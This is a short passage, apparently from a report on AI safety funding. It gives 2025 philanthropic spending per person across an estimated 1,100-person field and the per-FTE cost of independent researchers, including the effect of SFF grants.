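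Philanthropic money pays for conferences, advocacy and training programmes as well as researchers' time. In 2025, total philanthropic spending was $440,000 to $520,000 for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate, even though companies and governments paid more than 200 of them. The independent researchers in the narrow count cost about $135,000 per FTE that year, and would have cost less without the SFF's large grants.
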